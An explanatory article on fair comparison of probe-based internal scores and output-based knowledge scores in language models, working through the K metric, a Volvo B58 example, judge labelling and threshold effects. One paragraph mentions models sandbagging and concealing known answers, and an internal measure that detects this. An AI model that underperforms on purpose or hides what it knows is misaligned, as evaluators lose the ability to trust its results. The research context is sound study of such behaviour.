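# Fair comparison of internal and expressed knowledge scores in language models

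## Two ways of scoring what a language model knows

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. In learning to do this from very large collections of writing, the network also picks up facts, such as which city is the capital of France. Researchers have two ways to test whether a model knows a fact, both of which rate how likely a candidate answer is to be correct. They can compute an external score from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, or from the text it produces. They can also compute an internal score from the network's intermediate values while it processes the question and the answer.

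The two scores often disagree. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared them on two older models and three collections of questions and factual claims, and found the internal reading more accurate in all six combinations. For one of the models, GPT-J, the lead was 0.7 percentage points on one collection and 20.6 on another. The hidden-knowledge gap is the amount by which the internal score exceeds the external one, and many researchers take a positive gap as a sign that a model knows more than it expresses. It is evidence of that only if both scores come from the same test. If one method had easier questions, a more lenient metric or thousands of training examples that the other lacked, the gap may come from the test rather than the model. A comparison that rules this out is called a matched comparison.

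### From a question to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates, one that brings in information from other tokens in the text (attention) and one that works on the token's own vector (a feed-forward network), and adds both to the vector it received. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified:

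h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update(ℓ) + feed-forward update(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state of one token after layer ℓ. Researchers also call hidden states activations or representations, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use those two words interchangeably in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. In Llama 3.1 405B, an example in the textbook chapter *Transformers*, the hidden state is a vector of 16,384 numbers for each token at each of the 126 layers.

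After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in which a model has only four words to choose from after "So long and thanks for". The logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

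The last step is to pick a token, append it to the text and run the whole computation again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would produce "the" about one time in three. Question answering uses the same process. Given a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and a cue that an answer should follow, a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" has been appended, to "Darwin".

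A single answer is weak evidence of what a model knows. Sampling may pick an unlikely token, and greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer because it looks only one token ahead. Suppose the most likely first token has probability 0.4 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while another first token has probability 0.3 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding produces the first answer, which has probability 0.20, even though the second has probability 0.27. Researchers therefore prefer to score a set of correct and incorrect answers to each question instead of judging only the answer the model generated.

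### Where each score comes from

The most direct external score is P(a|q), the probability that the model would generate answer a to question q. It is the product of the answer's token probabilities. If "Charles" has probability 0.6 and "Darwin" after it 0.9, then P(a|q) for "Charles Darwin" is 0.54. A second external score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "correct" when it is shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct.

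One can also compute a score from the logits, the step before the output probabilities. If the model must reply YES or NO, the logit margin is the YES logit minus the NO logit. Under softmax, this margin equals log(P(YES)/P(NO)). Anyone who has the output probabilities can compute it, so it counts as an external score.

Internal scores come from the hidden states, usually by way of a linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects question–answer pairs with labels that mark each answer as correct or incorrect, runs every pair through the model, and records a hidden state, commonly the one at the last token of the answer. Logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, then finds one weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant, so that correct pairs score close to 1 and incorrect pairs close to 0:

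internal score = σ(w·h + b)

The term w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. For a new pair, the probe estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The language model does not change.

A probe on the last layer and a logit margin are both weighted sums of essentially the same hidden-state values. The probe's weights are learned from labelled examples of right and wrong answers, while the margin's weights come from the model's own training to produce text. A gap between the two scores can mean that the hidden state contains information the output step fails to use, or that one set of weights had a training advantage, such as the probe's labelled examples.

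Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, read the same verdict at three points: in a hidden state, in the YES–NO margin and in the emitted word, which depends on the cut-off between YES and NO. When a researcher allows only those two replies, the model computes the margin from the final hidden state and the reply from the margin, so neither step can add information about whether the answer is correct. The best possible predictor using the final hidden state would therefore do at least as well as the best possible predictor using the output. Some gap is unsurprising, and the important questions are how large it is and whether the output already contained the same information. Real probes fall short of this ideal, and one trained on too few examples can do worse than the output.

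Liu and colleagues caution that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. That information may be in the hidden state without affecting the answer.

### Accuracy and AUC

Scores need a metric before anyone can compare them. Take four statements, two true and two false, with invented scores.

| Statement | True? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | yes | 0.95 |
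| The capital of Australia is Sydney | no | 0.90 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | yes | 0.80 |
| The capital of France is Lyon | no | 0.60 |

Accuracy is the share of items whose scores fall on the correct side of a decision threshold, the cut-off that turns a score into an answer. With a threshold of 0.5, all four statements count as true and accuracy is 2 out of 4, or 0.50. With a threshold of 0.7, the same scores give an accuracy of 0.75.

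AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so it needs no cut-off. The table has four pairs of one correct and one incorrect item. Paris scores above both Sydney and Lyon, and Canberra scores above Lyon but below Sydney, so AUC is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. A score unrelated to the truth has an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

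### K and K*

AUC as computed above mixes questions. It gives credit for placing Paris above Sydney, though nobody would offer those two as rival answers to one question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, wanted a measure of whether a model can tell the right answer to a question from plausible wrong answers to that same question. Their measure, K, is the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. For a question q and a scoring method S:

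K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, correct answer) > S(q, incorrect answer)) ÷ (number of pairs)

A tie counts as a failure. The full definition averages K over different phrasings of the question and excludes any score with parameters fitted on the fact being tested. K* is the strict version, which is 1 if the score ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise. It is easy to explain but fragile, since one wrongly labelled candidate can change its value.

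Here is a candidate set for "What is the capital of France?", again with invented scores. The external score is P(a|q), and the internal score comes from a probe.

| Candidate | Correct? | External score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| The city of Paris | yes | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Lyon | no | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| London | no | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| New York City | no | 0.01 | 0.05 |

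Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. The external score ranks "Paris" above all three incorrect answers but "The city of Paris" above only "New York City", because the model would rarely phrase the answer that way. The external K is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, and K* is 0. The internal score ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so K and K* are both 1, and the hidden-knowledge gap in K is 0.33. Removing "The city of Paris" from the candidate set raises the external K to 1 and eliminates the gap, even though the model has not changed.

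The four statements in the earlier table give an average K of 0.5 but an AUC of 0.75. K is 1 for the French question because its one pair is ranked correctly, and 0 for the Australian question because Sydney scores higher than Canberra.

### When a gap counts as hidden knowledge

With K in hand, Gekhman and colleagues state a criterion. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal score,

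average K (internal score) > highest average K among all external scores + Δ

where Δ is a margin large enough to exclude chance variation. The two sides carry unequal burdens. One internal score is enough, since the aim is to show that the information exists somewhere inside the model, and a failed probe proves little because a better one might succeed. The external side has to lose with every score it can field. Its champion is the single external score with the best average over the whole set of facts, not the best one for each question.

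Researchers cannot test every external score, because each new wording of the P(True) prompt creates another. In practice they try a handful, so a finding of hidden knowledge holds only relative to the scores they tried. A better external score found later can shrink or close the gap without any change to the model. The average relative gap of 40% that Gekhman and colleagues report for three models also depends on which external scores they tested.

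A model may sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities, and its outputs do not show whether it is withholding an answer or doesn't know it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes an internal measure that stayed high when models concealed answers they knew. After unlearning, a procedure for deleting knowledge from a model, the measure fell to the level seen for questions whose answers the models had never known. Gekhman and colleagues warn that undisclosed knowledge could surface unexpectedly and expose sensitive information. They also hope that if a model stores facts it fails to state, better methods might bring them out and make its answers more reliable. Talk of models lying goes further than the older evidence supports, though. Liu and colleagues looked for cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong,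 and found a substantial number in only one of their three datasets, where the probe also made many errors.

A hidden-knowledge gap can bear on any of this only if the following are the same for the internal and the external score:

- the metric, so that a ranking on one side does not compete with a yes-or-no decision on the other;
- the questions, including the effect of any filter that removes some of them;
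- the candidate answers, and the labels that mark them as correct or incorrect;
- the care that goes into choosing a score, since the best probe out of dozens of layers deserves a rival that also won a selection;
- the labelled examples and the tuning available to each side;
- the baselines, among them the chance level and a text-only baseline, a predictor that has the words of the question and answer but nothing from inside the model under test;
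- the scale of the result, because the same two numbers give a different gap in absolute points, as a percentage of the external score, or after a correction for chance.

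## A matched comparison step by step

Gekhman and colleagues defined K and K* and, in the same study, used them to compare internal and external scores on identical questions, with identical candidate answers and labels. This makes the study a good reference case. They tested three openly available models: Llama 3 8B from Meta, Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, and Gemma 2 9B from Google. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the weights it learns in training. All three models had to answer from memory, without consulting documents.

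### The questions

Each fact in the study is a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The triplets come from the public database Wikidata through EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns each one into a question using a fixed template, such as "Who is the author of [X]?".

Gekhman and colleagues sorted 24 relations by whether the answer is hard to guess and whether only one level of detail is right. Capitals are too easy to guess, since there are only about 200 and a model that names prominent cities will get some right without knowing the answers. Birthplaces have more than one right level of detail, because a city, a state and a country can all be correct. The study used four relations that meet both criteria: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. A fifth, a person's child, also qualified, but the study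 left it out because it overlaps with the question about spouses and every extra relation takes more computing time.

They removed duplicates, questions with more than one gold answer and questions whose text contains the gold answer, then drew 500 questions for each relation. If labelling failed for any candidate answer, they discarded the whole question. They set aside a tenth of the remainder for choosing among probes. That left 1,770 test questions for Llama, 1,683 for Mistral and 1,735 for Gemma. The totals differ because each model produces its own answers, so labelling fails on different questions. Within each model, the internal and external scores are computed on the same questions.

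### The candidate answers

For "Who is [X] married to?" the full set of plausible answers is everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people. A random sample from that set would consist almost entirely of names that any scoring method could rule out, so every method would look good.

Gekhman and colleagues therefore took the candidate answers from the model under test. For each question, they recorded the greedy answer and sampled another 1,000 at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The wrong candidates are then answers the model is likely to give. A thousand samples cover nearly all the answers a model is likely to produce. On the author questions, the last 200 samples from Mistral added only 0.003 to the total probability covered by the sampled answers.

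For 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong, and for 64% the exact gold answer never appeared. In those cases the researchers added the gold answer by hand, which itself changes the scores. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions for which every sampled answer was correct, because those questions had no incorrect answer to rank against a correct one.

A model can score an answer it never produced. The researchers build the text as if the model had given that answer, run it through the model once, and record the probability of each answer token. They take the hidden states for the probe from text built the same way, so an added gold answer goes through the same procedure for the internal and expressed scores.

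### The four scores

Three of the scores are external. The first is P(a|q). Every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1, so long answers tend to get low scores, and the length-normalised version corrects for this by taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens:

normalised P(a|q) = P(a|q)^(1/n)

If an answer has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, its P(a|q) is 0.0625 and its normalised score is 0.5. For P(True), the model has to reply A if an answer is correct and B if it is incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B.

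The internal score comes from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions with labelled answers. The external scores had no such training.

### The Volvo B58 question

One of the manufacturer questions reads "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the gold answer is "Volvo Buses". But B58 is also the name of an engine made by BMW, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761. In 1,000 samples it never produced "Volvo Buses", so the researchers added that answer to the set. The judge that labelled the answers also accepted "Volvo". These are the scores Gekhman and colleagues published for all six candidates:

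| Candidate | Correct? | P(a\|q) | Normalised P(a\|q) | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |

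Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs.

Under P(a|q), "Volvo" scores below "BMW" but above "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", which gives three correctly ordered pairs. "Volvo Buses" has the lowest unrounded score of the six, so it adds none, and K is 3/8, or 0.375.

Length normalisation lowers K slightly, to 2/8 (0.25), because "BMW Group" now scores higher than "Volvo", 0.114 to 0.110. The published figures fit a square root for "Volvo" and a cube root for "BMW Group", and a cube root raises a number between 0 and 1 by more. Normalisation is meant to help long answers, but here it helps a wrong one, and "Volvo Buses" stays at the bottom.

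P(True) does much better on "Volvo Buses", which scores above "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" and level with "BMW Group". "Volvo" scores above only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". P(True) therefore orders five of the eight pairs correctly, so K is 5/8, or 0.625.

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so its K is 8/8 = 1. K* is 1 for the probe and 0 for each of the external scores. P(True) has the highest K of the external scores on this question, 0.625, so the hidden-knowledge gap in K is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375.

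The probe's scores are all rather low. Even "Volvo Buses" gets only 0.465, below one half, and "Volvo" gets 0.080, barely more than the 0.065 for "BMW Group". K depends only on the order of the scores, so a pair that the probe wins by 0.015 counts as much as one it wins by 0.463. The eight wins mean that the ordering is right, but not that the probe would have declared either answer correct.

### Ties

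The P(True) count depends on how ties are scored, because "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" are tied at 0.980. K counts a tie as a loss, but AUC usually gives half credit. With half credit, K for P(True) would be 5.5/8, or about 0.69, and the gap would shrink from 0.375 to about 0.31.

There is a reasonable case for the strict rule. If a right answer and a wrong one get the same score, the score is no evidence that the model knows which is right, and someone using it to choose between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" would have to guess. But a guess would be right half the time, and the strict rule gives no credit for that. A method that gave every candidate the same score would get a K of 0, which is worse than picking at random.

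In a matched comparison, the rule matters to the extent that ties are more common on one side. A probe's output is a continuous number that rarely repeats exactly. Scores taken from a model's text are far coarser. If a model has to rate answers in whole numbers from 1 to 10, many pairs will tie, and the strict rule counts every tie against the external side. P(True) falls in between, since it can bunch up near 1 when the model is inclined to accept nearly everything, as happened with four of the six candidates here. Researchers can measure how much the rule matters by reporting K both ways, using the scores they already have.

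### Who decides which answers are correct

These counts all depend on correct labels. Labeling up to 1,000 different answers per question by hand is impractical. String matching would avoid that work, but it accepts an answer only if its text is identical to the gold answer after some tidying, so it would reject "Volvo" in the example above.

Gekhman and colleagues instead used a language model as a judge, Qwen2.5 14B, which is larger than the three models under test and belongs to a different family. They gave the judge the question, the gold answer and the proposed answer, and asked it whether the two answers refer to the same thing. Simple prompts did not work well enough, so they wrote the instructions as a small decision tree. For a question about a spouse, the judge first checks that the gold answer names a person, then that the proposed answer does, then whether they are the same person.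 If it decides they are different, it must check again before rejecting the answer, and it can report an error if the check fails. The researchers ran the judge only on answers that string matching had not already accepted.

To test the judge, they labelled 1,080 answers by hand, half of which the judge had accepted and half of which it had rejected. Wrong answers outnumber right ones by about 60 to 1, so a plain random sample would have contained few right answers. They then weighted the results back to the true proportions. On the spouse questions, for example, string matching accepted 669 answers. The judge accepted another 2,887, and 129 of the 135 that the researchers checked were correct, so about 2,759 of the 2,887 should be. That makes about 3,428 correct answers in total, of which string matching found 19.5%.

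| Relation | Correct answers found by string matching | Correct answers found by the judge | Share of accepted answers that are correct (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 19.5% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Author | 35.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Manufacturer | 18.6% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Record label | 39.6% | 100% | 100% |

So string matching missed between 60% and 81% of the correct answers. Its accuracy was still above 98% on every relation, because nearly all the candidates were wrong and it rejected nearly everything. A labeller that rejected every answer would be about as accurate.

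For the spouse questions, the judge's 100% rests on a hand check of 135 rejected answers, none of which turned out to be correct. A sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 2%. The judge rejected 311,324 answers on this relation, so a 2% error rate would mean it missed more than 6,000 correct answers, compared with the 3,428 the study counted. A rate that high is unlikely because most of the rejected answers plainly name somebody else, but Gekhman and colleagues expect the true figure to be slightly below 100%. The hand check still establishes that the judge finds far more correct answers than string matching does.

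### What a wrong label does to K

The Volvo question can be rerun with the same scores but different labels. If string matching had labelled the answers, it would have wrongly rejected "Volvo", leaving one correct and five incorrect candidates, or five pairs. If the judge had instead wrongly accepted "BMW", there would be three correct and three incorrect candidates, or nine pairs.

| Score | Published labels | "Volvo" rejected | "BMW" accepted |
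|---|---|---|---|
| P(a\|q) | 0.375 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Normalised P(a\|q) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.556 |
| P(True) | 0.625 | 0.80 | 0.667 |
| Probe | 1 | 1 | 0.778 |
| Gap (probe minus best external score) | 0.375 | 0.20 | 0.111 |

Changing the label of "BMW" to correct cuts the gap by nearly half in one case and by more than two thirds in the other. The change hurts the probe, which had correctly scored "BMW" low under the original label, and helps P(a|q), which had wrongly scored it at the top. The probe's K* drops from 1 to 0.

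Gekhman and colleagues rely mainly on K because they describe it as less sensitive to labelling errors than K*. But a single wrong label can still change K a lot, even with many more than six candidates, depending on the kind of error. Suppose a question has one answer labelled "correct" and 100 labelled "incorrect", and a score ranks every truly correct answer above every wrong one. If one of the 100 is really a paraphrase of the correct answer and scores above it, the score loses one pair in 100, so K is 0.99 and K* is 0. If all 100 are wrong but the judge accepts one of them, there are two "correct" answers and 99 "incorrect" ones, making 198 pairs. A good score ranks the wrongly accepted answer among the wrong ones, perhaps at the very bottom, where it loses all 99 of its pairs and K falls to 0.50. The drop is this large because each answer labelled "correct" accounts for a large share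 of the pairs when there are very few of them.

By that reasoning, the last column of the judge's results matters most. On manufacturers, about one accepted answer in eleven was wrong. Random errors would tend to make a gap look smaller than it is, because they lower the better score more than the worse one. But a judge's errors need not be random. If it tends to accept wrong answers that resemble the gold answer, and one of the scores also favours such answers, the errors raise that score. The hand check counts the errors but doesn't show which score they favour. A researcher could check this by recomputing the gap on the hand-labelled answers alone, although 1,080 answers spread over thousands of questions would leave few complete candidate sets.

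### The result

The comparison covers twelve settings, one for each pairing of three models with four relations. In all twelve, the probe had a higher average K and a higher average K* than the best external score. Gekhman and colleagues set the margin Δ in their criterion by testing for statistical significance. In each setting, they shuffled the questions into 50 groups of eight or nine, averaged K within each group for the probe and for the best external score, and ran a paired t-test on the 50 differences. The probe's lead in K was significant at the 5% level in all twelve settings.

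The twelve settings provide less evidence than twelve independent confirmations would, because the questions come from one dataset and each model's single probe was used for all four relations. The t-test accounts only for chance in the selection of questions, not for the effect of the P(True) prompt's wording.

The best external score was P(True) in every setting, and the average relative gap of 40% is the probe's lead over it as a percentage of its K. The models varied widely around that average:

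| Model | Relative gap in K | Accuracy of the greedy answer | Accuracy of the probe's top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 22.1% | 25.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 18.8% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57% | 22.7% | 23.7% |

The last two columns come from a separate experiment, in which the researchers had the probe choose one of the model's sampled answers, with no gold answer added, and compared the result with greedy decoding. A larger gap in K did not mean more usable knowledge here. Gemma had the largest gap but gained the least, one percentage point, while Llama, with by far the smallest gap, gained 3.3 points.

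K averages over every pair, whereas choosing an answer depends only on which candidate scores highest. If a probe scores the right answer above 95 of 100 wrong ones, K is 0.95, but the probe still picks a wrong answer. The candidates also differ, because K counts questions on which the model never sampled a correct answer, and on those questions the probe has no correct answer to choose. In a later version of the study, Gekhman and colleagues caution that a higher K improves the chances of picking the right answer but does not guarantee it.

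Some of the gain in accuracy also does not come from hidden states. Picking the sampled answer with the highest P(a|q) gave 23.6% for Llama and 23.2% for Gemma, which leaves the probe 1.8 points ahead for Llama and half a point ahead for Gemma. The published table for this experiment omits P(True), the strongest external score in the main experiment, so it is unclear how much of the probe's lead would remain in a comparison with it.

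### Limits of the study

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Sampling a thousand answers for each question and model produces more than five million answers, and the judge had to label every distinct one that string matching had not accepted. Gekhman and colleagues give this as their reason for staying with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the later version they added Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, but cut the samples to 200 per question. The probe again led on all four relations, with an average relative gap of 12.5%, close to Llama's 14%. Because they tested only one larger model, from a different family and with fewer samples, we can't tell whether size affected the gap. The results also provide little evidence about today's leading commercial models, whose hidden states outside researchers generally cannot read.

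The work required also explains why Gekhman and colleagues used only the original phrasing of each question from EntityQuestions, although K is defined as an average over different phrasings. This applies to all four scores but may not affect them equally. The probe was trained on questions that used the same four templates as the test, while P(a|q) depends directly on how natural the wording is for the model. Most people would not ask "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" If the model would assign "Volvo Buses" a higher probability under a better wording, part of the gap on this question comes from the template. Scoring the same candidates under a few paraphrases would show whether it does, and would take more passes through the model but no new labels.

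The prompt that told the models to answer raises a similar doubt. The researchers revised it until the models reliably produced the right type of answer, such as a person for a question about a spouse, and did not tune it further. They acknowledge that a carefully written instruction might perform significantly better. Such a change would directly affect P(a|q).

Finally, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of each fact separately, without considering related facts. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France, so one might hesitate to say that a model knows the first fact if it gets the second wrong. Under their definition, a model could have a K of 1 on a question and still get related facts wrong, whichever score one uses.

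## Comparing rankings with rankings and decisions with decisions

Unlike K and AUC, accuracy depends on the decision threshold as well as on the order of the scores. A score can place every correct answer above every incorrect one and still have an accuracy of 0.50 if all its values fall on the same side of the threshold. If a probe has an AUC of 0.96 and a model has an accuracy of 0.50, part of the difference may come from better ordering and part from a badly placed threshold, and we can't tell from these two numbers how much comes from each.

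A yes-or-no answer is itself a very coarse score, 1 for YES and 0 for NO, so it has an AUC too. Suppose a model says YES to a share t of the correct candidates and a share f of the incorrect ones. Giving ties half credit,

AUC of the answer = t(1 − f) + ½[tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)] = (1 + t − f)/2

When half the candidates are correct, the AUC of the model's yes-or-no answers equals their accuracy, so an accuracy of 0.50 can be put on the same scale as an AUC. But each answer records only which side of the threshold the model's score fell on, while the probe's AUC uses the full ordering of its scores.

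### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues measured the effect this mismatch can have. Their test uses 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written out in 20 subject areas, giving 600 sets of premises. The model reads the premises and a candidate conclusion, then answers YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Each set appears once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differs by a single change of meaning. The change reverses the claim in 527 of the 600 false versions and swaps names or parts of the sentence in the rest. Half of the resulting 1,200 items are valid, and no judge is needed to label them.

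The smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES to all 1,200. It also answered YES to 503 further false conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules, and it kept answering YES when they reversed the two options. Its accuracy on the balanced set is exactly 0.500.

They then trained a linear probe on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested on every structure. They chose the layer using only the training structures, and it was layer 18 every time. The probe's AUC was 0.964 (95% interval 0.950 to 0.976). With a threshold of 0.5 on the probe's output, its accuracy was 0.898.

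The model's output usually ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones, although those numbers make it look as if the model knows nearly everything and reveals nothing. The YES–NO logit margin, which needed no training, had an AUC of 0.887. But all 1,200 margins were positive, so the model always answered YES. The margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer changes.

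### Moving the threshold

Villuri and colleagues fitted a single number, a new threshold for the margin, on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.810. The margin is the logarithm of P(YES)/P(NO), so the fitted threshold of about 2.93 corresponds to a YES probability of about 95% if YES and NO are the only possible replies. The new rule accepts a conclusion at or above that probability, while the default rule accepts it at 50%.

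The repair doesn't need labelled examples. Placing the threshold at the median margin, so that half the replies become NO, also gave 0.810, but this relies on knowing that half the conclusions are valid, which users rarely know in practice. Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. On the 1,120 items in that test, they moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 0.819. The margin's AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly shifted the scores.

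The right threshold varies with the prompt, though, even for the same model. A threshold taken from one phrasing of the question and applied to another gave accuracy between 0.77 and 0.83 if the two phrasings had similar offsets, and between 0.63 and 0.75 if the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Estimating the threshold from prompts with placeholder text instead of real premises gave an accuracy of only 0.559.

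Why did the repaired accuracy stop at 0.810 when the AUC was 0.887? Even a score with the best possible threshold usually has a lower accuracy than AUC on a balanced test. Suppose the margins of the valid and invalid conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)  and  best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Villuri and colleagues measured a separation of 1.72 for the margin. The formulas give an AUC of 0.888 and a best accuracy of 0.805, very close to the 0.887 and 0.810 they observed. The curves are an idealisation, but they account for nearly all the difference.

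### One gap, four sizes

The study contains enough numbers to compute the gap at 0.6 billion parameters in four ways.

| What the researcher subtracts | Calculation | "Gap" |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy from probe's AUC | 0.964 − 0.500 | 0.464 |
| Model's accuracy from probe's accuracy | 0.898 − 0.500 | 0.398 |
| Model's accuracy after threshold repair from probe's accuracy | 0.898 − 0.810 | 0.088 |
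| Margin's AUC from probe's AUC | 0.964 − 0.887 | 0.076 |

(The last difference is 0.077 in the rounded figures and 0.076 in the unrounded ones.)

Both numbers in the second row are accuracies, but only the probe's threshold was fitted to labelled data. The constant b in the probe's formula shifts its scores so that 0.5 is a sensible cutoff. The model's margin was cut at zero, with no adjustment for this prompt. Fitting the margin's threshold in the same way removes 0.310 of the 0.398 gap.

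The third and fourth rows are both fair comparisons. The fourth shows how much better the probe orders conclusions, and the third shows how many more correct decisions that ordering produces once the probe and the margin each have a good threshold. Because accuracy and AUC run on different scales, it makes no sense to subtract one of these gaps from the other or average them. Mixing the metrics can produce a gap even when a score is compared with itself. The margin's AUC is 0.077 higher than its repaired accuracy, which is as large as the real gap between the probe and the margin.

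The raw accuracy of 0.500 correctly describes the verdicts a user gets from this model, which answers YES every time. But most of the 0.464 gap in the first row can be recovered from the output probabilities. The mismatched comparison would lead a reader to conclude that only a probe of the hidden states can recover it.

A gap of 0.076 remains between the probe and the margin (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096). The probe scored higher in all 2,000 resamplings of the proof structures.

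### Larger models and other prompts

The same comparison on two larger models in the Qwen3 family gave these results:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Accuracy, only YES or NO allowed | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
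| Probe AUC minus margin AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

At 4 billion parameters the threshold is already in the right place, and fitting one changes almost nothing. The 8-billion model's free replies are less accurate than the 4-billion model's, but 113 of its 1,200 replies contain neither YES nor NO, and the study counts them as wrong. Accuracy is 0.937 among the replies that do contain an answer, and restricting the model to the two words, or reading the margin, recovers answers for the rest. Counting the unanswered replies as wrong inflates the difference between the probe's AUC and the accuracy. That difference is 0.141 at 8 billion parameters and only 0.057 at 4 billion, which would suggest that the larger model has more hidden knowledge. When both scores are measured in AUC, the gap shrinks slightly from 4 to 8 billion parameters, and at both sizes the interval only just excludes zero.

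Villuri and colleagues also tested whether the threshold explains why accuracy changes so much with the wording of a prompt. They used 120 configurations, combining five models from three families with three phrasings, four pairs of answer words and two orders for the options. In 90 of these, the answer words carried their ordinary meaning, as YES and NO do. Across those 90, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond about two standard deviations, it was at chance.

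Some of that relation is guaranteed, because a threshold far from the scores has to produce bad decisions. With the bell curves above and a separation of 1.72, accuracy would be about 0.81 with the threshold in the middle of the scores, 0.65 with it one standard deviation off and 0.52 at two, while AUC would be 0.89 in all three cases. The researchers needed data to find that the ordering changed little while the offset moved. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5, accuracy ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 over 18 configurations and margin AUC only from 0.954 to 0.968. Across the models, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as margin AUC. After the researchers fitted one threshold per configuration, the standard deviation of the 4-billion model's accuracy fell from 0.107 to 0.022.

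The other 30 configurations used arbitrary symbols, for example "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. Here the larger models' margins reversed. In one option order, the 4-billion model had a margin AUC of 0.03, so the invalid conclusion got the higher margin in 97% of pairs. No threshold can fix this, and accuracy with the fitted one was about 0.50. An AUC of 0.03 carries as much information as one of 0.97, because reversing the margin's sign turns one into the other. A researcher who compared a probe with this margin on the same metric would report a very large gap caused by a mix-up over which letter stands for which verdict. So even a comparison of AUC with AUC needs a check for output AUCs far below 0.5.

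### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are at chance, the two AUCs together help to locate the failure. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the scores |
| Concealed | about 0.5 | high | only access to the hidden states |
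| Absent | low | low | nothing, as far as a linear probe can tell |

On the logic items, the 0.6-billion-parameter model is mostly in the first regime, with a small part in the second. Only the second is hidden knowledge in the strong sense, where the hidden state contains information that the output lacks.

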